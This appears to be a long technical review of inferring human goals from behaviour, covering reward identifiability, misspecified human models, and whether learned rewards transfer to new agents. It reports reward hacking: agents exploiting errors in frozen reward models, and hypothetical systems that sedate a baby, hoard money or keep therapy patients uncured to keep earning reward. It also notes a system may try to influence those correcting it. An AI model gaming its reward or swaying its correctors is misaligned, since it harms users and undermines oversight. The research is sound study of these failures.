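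Suppose the shortest program for the person's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that explain her policy can also generate it, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The absurd pair that ignores goals needs only the policy and a short instruction of perhaps 100 bits. The true pair must also separate her mistakes from her intentions. If that takes 5,000 bits on top of the policy, the true pair is 4,900 bits longer than the absurd pair. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit then favours the absurd pair by 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

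These numbers are invented. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length, but they only conjecture that the true pair is longer. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner has to contain such quantities. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and a person's judgement of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

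The conjecture could be false if Taylor's picture of the brain is right. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then simulate the parts of her brain that pursue her goals, and the true pair would need few or no extra bits. But the reversed pair would still be nearly as short, because a programmer can make it by adding two minus signs to the true pair. So we can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simpler pair.

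### Rewards that lead to the same actions

Even the behaviour of a perfectly rational person does not fully determine what their goals are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged, however much data there is. They call a reward function partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a group of reward functions but not to a single one.

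A reward function can change without affecting behaviour if reward moves between the possible results of an action while the average stays the same. Suppose the coffee grinder wakes the baby 30 per cent of the time. A reward of −10 for each waking gives grinding an average of −3, and so does a reward of −3 for grinding whether the baby wakes or not. Both reward functions lead to the same choices in this kitchen, but the choices could differ with a quieter grinder, because only the first function's average would change.

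Another change, called potential shaping, makes no difference to the best actions in any environment. It attaches a number Φ to every state and adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 when the coffee tin is open and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original reward is 0 for opening the tin and 2 for then making coffee. After shaping, opening the tin is worth 0.9, making the coffee is worth 1, and closing the tin again without making any is worth −1. The total, discounted to the start, is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the original function and 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 under the shaped one.

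A machine could serve the person equally well using either reward function. But under the original function, opening the tin is only a means to coffee, while the shaped function also rewards the opening itself. Someone who read each function as a list of terminal goals would get two different lists, even though both functions fit the same behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that whether ambiguity about the reward function matters depends on what the reward function will be used for. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in that use. Data that are good enough for choosing an action may therefore be too ambiguous for writing down what someone wants for its own sake.

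### Wrong human models

A machine can narrow down the goals by assuming a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that researchers can improve these models but never make one completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. For example, most IRL methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate. But someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days may take the $100 on day 30, a reversal that a constant rate rules out.

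Inferring a person's goals with the wrong model of how she makes decisions can be worse than not inferring them at all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, works through the nights and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that models her as impatient might infer that she enjoys the late nights for their own sake. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

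In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate compare how much error the three standard models of human behaviour can tolerate. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates none, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. A related model, in which people maximise reward while keeping their behaviour varied, falls in between. However, they found that none of the three is robust to every small deviation.

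The lunch example suggests why. Suppose the Boltzmann model, with the person's true goals, predicts that she will take salad 51 times in 100. She actually takes it 49 times because the cake is nearer the till. The model is wrong by only two percentage points, but the machine infers that she prefers cake. If she chooses lunch erratically, her true preference for salad could be strong.

These are worst cases, and experiments are more encouraging. *Human irrationality* (2021), an empirical study that Skalse and Abate cite, found that wrong models led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It also shows that biases can be informative. In one example, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a machine can infer her preference, but only if it models her as optimistic.

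### Learning the biases from data

If designers can't write an accurate human model, a neural network might learn one. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares had rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers also added Boltzmann noise to each type.

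The method used a neural network to model the person's planning. Two versions relied on assumptions that could exclude the absurd explanations. One was given the rewards for some of the tasks, so it could learn how the person plans from those tasks before inferring the rewards for the others. The other started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Both assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

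The table below gives the results for the simulated person who planned perfectly. The last column shows the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred reward function.

| Method | Actions predicted in new grids | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained first on tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
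| Network that started as an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Of the four methods, the network with no starting assumption was by far the worst at inferring the goal, though a developer choosing by predictive accuracy would have picked it because it predicted behaviour best. Shah told AXRP that a randomly chosen reward function would have done about as well as the network at matching the goal. The exact algorithm recovered the goal almost perfectly, yet it was the worst predictor, partly because several actions were often equally good.

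Averaged over all the simulated people, the networks that learned biases collected 86 to 90 per cent of the possible reward. Similar networks collected 80 per cent when they assumed Boltzmann behaviour and 67 per cent when they assumed perfect behaviour. Shah and colleagues judged this gain small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a network, but the comparison depends on the person. The exact algorithm did well with people who had a bias but no noise, although its share of the reward fell to 87.5 per cent with the short-sighted ones. It collected only 8.7 per cent when an otherwise perfect planner made Boltzmann-style mistakes.

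Later work has mostly been less ambitious. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, fitted only β instead of a whole planner. By 2020, Shah himself mostly favoured the Boltzmann model as a default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He acknowledged that the model would probably treat a systematic mistake as something the person wanted. He was also not at all convinced that his 2019 method would matter for advanced AI.

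### People wrongly assumed to be teaching

CIRL gives people a reason to teach, so a CIRL robot may assume that it is being taught. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when this assumption is wrong. They compared a literal robot with a pragmatic one, which expects people to teach.

Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. With an ordinary person, the literal robot, which assumes she is not teaching, does at least as well as the pragmatic one, which assumes she is, because the literal robot is designed for her. If she starts teaching the literal robot, the result cannot get worse, because they define teaching as behaviour that does at least as well with that robot as ordinary behaviour does.

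They then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points a learner would collect after watching them. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

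Part of the reason was that only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of this mixture didn't help. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example to explain how this can happen.

Suppose nine people buy a drink. Three want a pleasant taste, and two of them buy a latte and one buys black coffee. The other six want to stay awake, and two of them buy black coffee and four buy an energy drink. An accurate model gives people who want to stay awake a one in three chance of buying black coffee, while an inaccurate model gives them a two in three chance. If the robot starts with even odds between the two goals and sees someone buy black coffee, the accurate model leaves the odds even. The inaccurate model gives a 67 per cent probability that she wants to stay awake, and two of the three people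 who buy black coffee do. The inaccurate model therefore assigns a higher probability to all three buyers' true goals, 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15, compared with 0.5³ ≈ 0.13 for the accurate model.

The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to offset an error in the robot's starting odds. The robot started at even odds, but twice as many people want to stay awake as want a pleasant taste. With the right starting odds, the accurate model scores 0.15 and the inaccurate one 0.13. A designer who improves one part of a human model can therefore make the inferences worse until the other parts are also corrected.

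Lazarski and Fernández Fisac later argued for pragmatic robots from calculations alone, so Milli and Dragan's data are still a reason not to assume that people will teach as the model expects.

### What questions add

A robot that can ask questions and hear objections has much better evidence than one that only watches. Shah expects that a machine planning a city would read books about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the user. He told AXRP that watching people and inferring their goals would be much less than a fifth of the work.

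The theorem still applies if the machine asks the person about her goals, because her answers are also behaviour. Christiano's table already includes everything she would say in reply to any question. If she says she wants salad and then eats cake, the machine has to decide whether her words or her choices are the better guide to her goals. Asking helps because people can reasonably assume that sincere answers are usually true. That assumption is part of a model of the person, and her behaviour alone can't confirm it.

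Cooperation can also mislead a robot that overestimates how much the person knows. Suppose she never presses the steam button because she doesn't know what it does. A robot that assumes she knows will infer that she dislikes frothed milk. Skalse and Abate cite research in which mistakes about the options a person was choosing from sometimes led to catastrophic errors in the inference.

A well-designed question can still reveal a lot about a person's goals with only a weak assumption. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets for the same prize double the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one. Suppose the woman who eats cake 7 times in 10 also picks two tickets over one 9 times in 10. Then β times the value of a ticket is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and her preference for cake is worth 0.85 / 2.2 ≈ 0.39 tickets. Assuming she wants more tickets also rules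 out a negative β. The calculation still assumes she is equally careful about tickets and lunch. If her β is half as large at lunch, the preference is worth 0.77 tickets.

### How much a machine has to assume

Mindermann and Armstrong say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a machine make such judgements too.

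The experiments by Shah and colleagues give this hope some support. Starting the network as an optimal planner raised the average reward collected from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent. But the researchers had built their simulated people to plan fairly well, so the assumption was true. It is probably also true of someone making coffee, but much less certain for someone choosing a career or voting on a tax.

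Christiano similarly argues that researchers can already infer goals well enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The remaining ambiguity is also less likely to matter in narrow domains. A robot that serves lunch can bring someone cake whether her preference for it is weak or strong, as long as it has ruled out that she really wants salad.

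### Whether there is one utility function to find

All these replies assume that the person has a reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption. The argument rests on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function ranks any two outcomes or rates them as equal. If some of a person's values can't be ranked against each other or rated as equal, no utility function represents them completely, and the "true utility function" that assistance games try to estimate doesn't exist.

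Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near her sick father may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would be enough to make her choose the job, but it may not be. A robot using the Boltzmann model can't represent this. If she says on 7 days out of 10 that she will take the job, the robot records a preference for the job of 0.85/β. Spizzirri points out that a robot in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but always assumes that she has one.

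Spizzirri argues that giving the machine several separate objectives instead of a single number only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually act. It then has to weigh the objectives against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. A higher-level rule for resolving conflicts would itself express a value, and people would disagree about that too.

Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and even if he is right, it rules out only some comparisons. Someone who can't rank the job against her father may have no trouble ranking coffee against decaf. A partial ranking is enough for many tasks, and a machine can ask her about the rest. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and doesn't claim to have proved that every specification would fail. Spizzirri mainly objects to a specification that nobody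 revises while an increasingly autonomous machine changes the world around it.

The objection is most serious for a written list of terminal goals. If some values have no common measure, an accurate list would have to leave some comparisons blank. A machine using the list would then need a rule for handling those blanks, and the person's past choices would not provide one.

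## Whether an inferred specification works in another system

A reward function that fits everything one machine has observed can still fail when a different machine pursues it. The data test the function only in the situations they contain. A new machine, especially a more capable one, can reach other situations. It will pursue those with the highest scores, including any that the function scores too high by mistake.

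### How a small error becomes a large loss

Suppose a machine learns a reward function from 10,000 mornings in a woman's kitchen. On 9,999 of them, the function's scores match hers. On the other morning, an old robot knocked over the coffee pot, and the function gave the spilled coffee a score of 95, when it was worth −5 to her. The average error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, which looks excellent.

A new robot can pour a cup, which scores 2, or tip out the pot, which scores 95. It tips out the pot every morning, and each time she is 7 points worse off than if it had poured her a cup.

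A simple bound shows when this can happen. Let C be the largest factor by which either the new machine or an ideal one would visit any situation more often than the data did. Then

average loss ≤ 2 × C × average error.

The bound includes a factor of 2 because the function may both overrate what the new robot does and underrate what it should have done. If the new robot behaved much like the old one, C would be close to 1 and the loss would be at most about 0.02. But the robot that tips out the pot every morning has a C of 10,000, which raises the bound to 200, too high to be a useful guarantee. There is no bound for situations that never appear in the data. Another 10,000 mornings with the old robot would measure the average error more precisely, but would not make the new robot any less likely to tip out the pot.

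### Training a new agent on a finished reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the mildest kind of transfer, in which the new agent differs from the old one only because it starts from scratch. They first trained an agent and a reward model together, using a program to choose between two short clips of behaviour at a time. They then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. Because they had chosen the true reward function, they could use it to score both agents.

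In McKinney and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah earned reward for running forward and lost some for effort. The researchers varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but always collected 2,000 comparisons. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. More training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. The researchers suspect this happened because the best-trained agents produced mostly clips of good running, which gave the reward model little evidence about how to score the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

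A second experiment used a grid divided into two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely went outside, so the reward model had little data about the outside squares and gave some of them very high scores. Some new agents did better than the agents they replaced, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the one it replaced. The first agents performed about equally well with one model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

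These tasks were simple and the feedback was simulated. In a smaller grid, extra training of the first agent did not harm the new agents. McKinney and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had already applied the test to Atari games in 2018, but gave it only half a page.

Later researchers found the same failure in inverse reinforcement learning. In *EvIL* (2024), Sapora, Swamy and colleagues inferred rewards from 100 expert demonstrations and trained new agents on those rewards in the same environments. With a standard method, the new agent for a simulated robot called Ant earned a negative true reward, and the agents for three other robots stopped improving well short of the expert. They got much better results by averaging several reward models, keeping old behaviour in the training data, and occasionally restarting the agent during inference so that the data also included behaviour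 from early in learning.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a weaker effect. In one run, an agent exploited errors in a frozen reward model. The agent's predicted score rose far above any achievable true score, while its actual performance collapsed. But the effect on average performance was small and not statistically significant, and freezing the model did no harm where its training data had already captured the true reward.

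Retraining therefore does fail sometimes, but the failures can be avoided, at least in small tasks. Neither McKinney and colleagues nor Sapora and colleagues tested a more capable agent, since both trained their new agents with the same kind of algorithm as the old ones. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents sometimes scored higher on a faulty reward function but lower on the true one. However, those faulty functions were written by hand rather than inferred.

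### Money as an end in itself

One wrong entry can make a list of terminal goals fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an agent that moves between three states. The agent usually waits a long time in the common state, where it receives no reward. It then passes through an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1, to reach a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and returns to the common state.

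They prove that a reward function can go badly wrong if it gives the instrumental state even slight credit for what that state leads to. When M is large enough and the wait is long enough, the best policy under that function is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst policy available under the true reward function.

The same model can describe money. Suppose the woman from the kitchen works overtime only to pay for visits to her sister. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of overtime −1 and a visit 20. She is offered overtime after 15 ordinary days on average, and one day of overtime pays for one visit. If she takes the overtime and then visits, she gains 19 every 17 days on average.

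Now suppose a machine infers her goals and lists money as an end, with each day's overtime pay worth 3. A day of overtime then scores −1 + 3 = 2.

| Plan | Daily average by the inferred list | Daily average by her real goals |
|---|---|---|
| Work overtime once, then visit | 22/17 ≈ 1.3 | 19/17 ≈ 1.1 |
| Work overtime every day | 2 | −1 |

Her present employer never allows overtime two days in a row, so the false list recommends exactly what she would choose, and no test of her choices in this job would show that it is wrong. She then moves to a job with unlimited overtime, where a new system uses the same list to manage her calendar. It books overtime every day, so she earns more money but never sees her sister.

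A smaller mistake can also make the system hoard money. Under a condition that Marklund and colleagues derive, it hoards when a day of overtime scores more than 20/(15 + 1) = 1.25. If the average wait were 100 days instead of 15, a score above 20/101, or about 0.2, would be enough. So a smaller error leads to hoarding when she can have what she really wants less often.

Potential shaping also rewards means to a goal, but this is harmless because the agent loses the reward when it leaves the rewarded state and gets almost nothing extra for staying there. When money is an entry on a list of goals, there is no such deduction, so the agent is rewarded for it again every day.

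Common methods of reward learning can produce this error because people choose things partly for what they lead to. In the example, starting from a day of overtime is worth 16.8 more to her in the long run than starting from an ordinary day, and starting from a visit is worth 18.9 more. Suppose she compares single steps by these long-run values, but the machine assumes she compares only immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the machine will mistake the long-run values for rewards. It will conclude that she likes overtime almost as much as seeing her sister. If she compares longer clips instead, the machine learns a mixture of reward and long-run value, but in this example only 13 per cent long-run value is enough to cause hoarding.

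In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It keeps assigning one-minute exercises and never cures anyone, because cured patients would leave and it would earn no more reward from them.

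The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the thing people want is rare and a step towards it is unrewarding but easy to repeat. A person reading the list could correct it by deleting "money", if she noticed that she wanted it only for the visits. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes another remedy: fitting a model of choice that estimates immediate rewards and long-run values separately. This should reduce the error, but eliminating it may be too difficult.

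### Different concepts

Even a correct list of human goals may be hard to transfer to another system, because that system may not use the same concepts. Researchers call this translation problem ontology identification, and Taylor expects it to arise with more advanced systems. A machine's concepts may differ from people's partly because it works differently from a brain and partly because some human concepts are mistaken. For example, a seventeenth-century patient might have wanted her four humours in balance. A modern doctor would find nothing in the body that corresponds to humours and would have to decide what she really wanted, which was presumably to be healthy.

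Translation can go wrong even when the human concept is sound. Suppose the list includes the goal that the baby be asleep at seven, and the new system tracks breathing, movement and brain activity but has no single quantity for sleep. Its designers translate "asleep" as lying still with closed eyes and slow breathing. On ordinary nights this identifies sleep almost perfectly, but it also fits a sedated baby. A system looking for the most reliable way to meet the goal might therefore sedate the baby.

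In Van Roy's formal version of the problem, a machine builds its own description of the current state from its observations, but a person may keep track of the situation differently and define her rewards in terms of her own description. A method that learns her rewards then also has to learn how she describes the state.

A list of human goals in plain words may transfer easily between two language models, since both learned from human writing. With a less familiar kind of system, developers would need to check the translation in the unusual cases where nobody knows the right answers.

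### Goals about oneself

Taylor's other translation problem is indexicality, where words such as "my", "here" and "now" refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. In her example, Alice wants good food in her own stomach. If Bob adopted that goal word for word, he would feed himself. To help Alice, he has to restate it as a goal about her stomach and take different actions, such as cooking her a meal.

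Replacing "my" with a name is enough in this case, and CIRL does the equivalent by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of its own. Other goals need more than a change of name. If the woman who wants to be alert by nine flies to New York, the machine has to interpret "nine" as New York time. If she wants to write a novel, a machine that writes a better one in her name has not given her what she wanted. If she wants a garden that she finds beautiful, the machine needs a model of her taste.

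Taylor thinks that helping another agent in general would require a theory for translating meanings between agents' points of view, much as the theory of relativity translates positions and speeds between observers' points of view. She thinks this theory would be hard to work out. She expects less difficulty if people made themselves more capable instead, because the minds pursuing the goals would still be human.

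People restate each other's wishes every day without such a theory, so a limited assistant could probably do the same, and it could ask when unsure. A system given only the finished list could not ask, so whoever wrote the list would have to foresee which words needed restating.

### Rewards designed to transfer

Some researchers try to infer rewards that will still work when the environment changes. The earlier coffee grinder woke the baby 30 per cent of the time, so a penalty of 10 for each waking and a penalty of 3 for each use led to the same choices. If coffee is worth 2, grinding is worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average under either penalty.

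If a quieter grinder wakes the baby only 10 per cent of the time, grinding is worth 2 − 1 = 1 with the penalty for waking, but still −1 with the penalty for using the grinder. A robot that wrongly inferred the penalty for using the grinder would needlessly leave her without coffee.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a method for finding rewards that still work after such changes. One part of the system fits a reward function that scores the expert's behaviour above the agent's, while the agent learns to raise its own score. The method aims for a "disentangled" reward, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one that leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered.

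Researchers can get such a reward by letting it depend only on the current state. This excludes a penalty for the act of grinding, and potential shaping, which depends on the next state as well. The restriction helps only if the person's real goal also depends only on the state. If she dislikes the act of grinding for its own sake, a state-only reward may be unable to represent that dislike.

Another approach is to watch the person in more than one environment. If she leaves the noisy grinder alone but uses the quiet one, her choices fit a penalty w for waking the baby but not a fixed penalty of 3 for grinding. The choices require 0.3w > 2 and 0.1w < 2, so w is between about 6.7 and 20. A third grinder could narrow the range.

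Earlier researchers had proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to guarantee transfer, but they assumed the learner knew exactly how the expert would act. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the same conditions can't guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. They also gave an algorithm, with its own guarantee, for learning from several experts' demonstrations.

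In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which environment to watch the expert in next. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then in whichever one would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. After n rounds, the worst loss in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

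The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert makes choices in a known way, with a known degree of randomness. If the second assumption is wrong, an extra error remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Environments outside the original set can also introduce an error that no amount of data removes. This limits the method for terminal goals, because designers can easily swap one grinder for another but can't watch a person make choices in a world that only a much more capable machine could create.

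With a single environment, even unlimited data may not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that, for many human models, the inferred reward may fail if the transition probabilities change in even one state. It may also fail if the new system discounts future rewards at a different rate. In the earlier shaping example, let Φ be 30 instead of 1 when the coffee tin is open. Opening the tin then earns 0.9 × 30 = 27, and making coffee earns 2 − 30 = −28. The total is

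27 − 0.9 × 28 = 1.8 for a robot with γ = 0.9, and

27 − 0.99 × 28 ≈ −0.7 for a more patient robot with γ = 0.99.

The original robot makes the coffee, but the more patient one leaves the tin shut. With the unshaped reward, both robots would make it.

Transfer is not guaranteed in these cases, but inferred rewards often transfer better than copied behaviour does. Sapora and colleagues tested their improved method on simulated robots whose limbs had different lengths from the expert's. Agents trained on the inferred reward did better than agents that only learned to copy the expert, which supports Ng and Russell's original reason for inferring rewards.

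### Limiting the search

Designers can also accept that the specification has mistakes and stop the new system from searching too hard for them. One way is to apply the drift penalty described earlier for language models. With a penalty of size κ, the best policy changes the odds between two actions according to

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in score / κ).

In the spilled coffee example, the old robot tipped over the pot once in 10,000 mornings, and the faulty function scores tipping it over 93 points above making a cup. With κ at 5, the new robot tips over the pot almost every morning. With κ at 20, it does so on about 1 per cent of mornings, but the penalty also limits improvements. If the old robot made a better cup, worth 3, on 10 per cent of mornings and an ordinary cup, worth 2, on nearly all the others, the new robot makes the better cup on only about 10.5 per cent of mornings.

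Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that the penalty therefore works best when the old behaviour was already good. That is a serious restriction for people who want to give a goal to a new system because the new system can do things the old one couldn't.

Using several reward models gives more choice in how to combine their scores. If one model scores the spilled coffee at 95 and four others correctly score it at −5, the average is 15, which is still higher than the 2 for a cup. A robot that went by the lowest score would pour the cup. Using the lowest score doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake.

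### Repairing the goal after transfer

People can also correct the specification after seeing what the new system does with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this for a reward function that a person has written by hand:

1. An agent trains on the current reward function.
2. A person compares examples of its behaviour with examples from an older policy that is considered safe.
3. A neural network learns a correction to add to the reward function.
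4. The agent trains again on the corrected function, and the process repeats.

The method is designed to leave the original scores unchanged where they agree with the person's choices. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from scores that are too high. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons to reach good performance. The comparisons were simulated.

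Correcting a reward can also make a robot perform worse. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a reward model that judges a robot's work from images. In 512 attempts at a task with drawers, it gave successes an average score of 0.64 and failures involving the wrong object 0.61. A rule intended to fix this removed the reward whenever the robot moved any other object by more than a millimetre. However, 85 of the robot's 88 successes had also moved another drawer that far, and training with the rule reduced the successes to 25. Altering the images that the reward model received separated the two cases better. The average score for wrong-object failures fell to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61.

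Repairing a specification after moving it to a new system gives up part of the separation between inferring a goal and acting on it. People can't finish the specification before the new system starts, because they need to see its behaviour to find the mistakes. If they run all the trials in a simulator, they can still finish it before the system has any real power, although the simulator may leave out the situations that matter most. In real-world trials, the system may again have a reason to influence the people who correct it.
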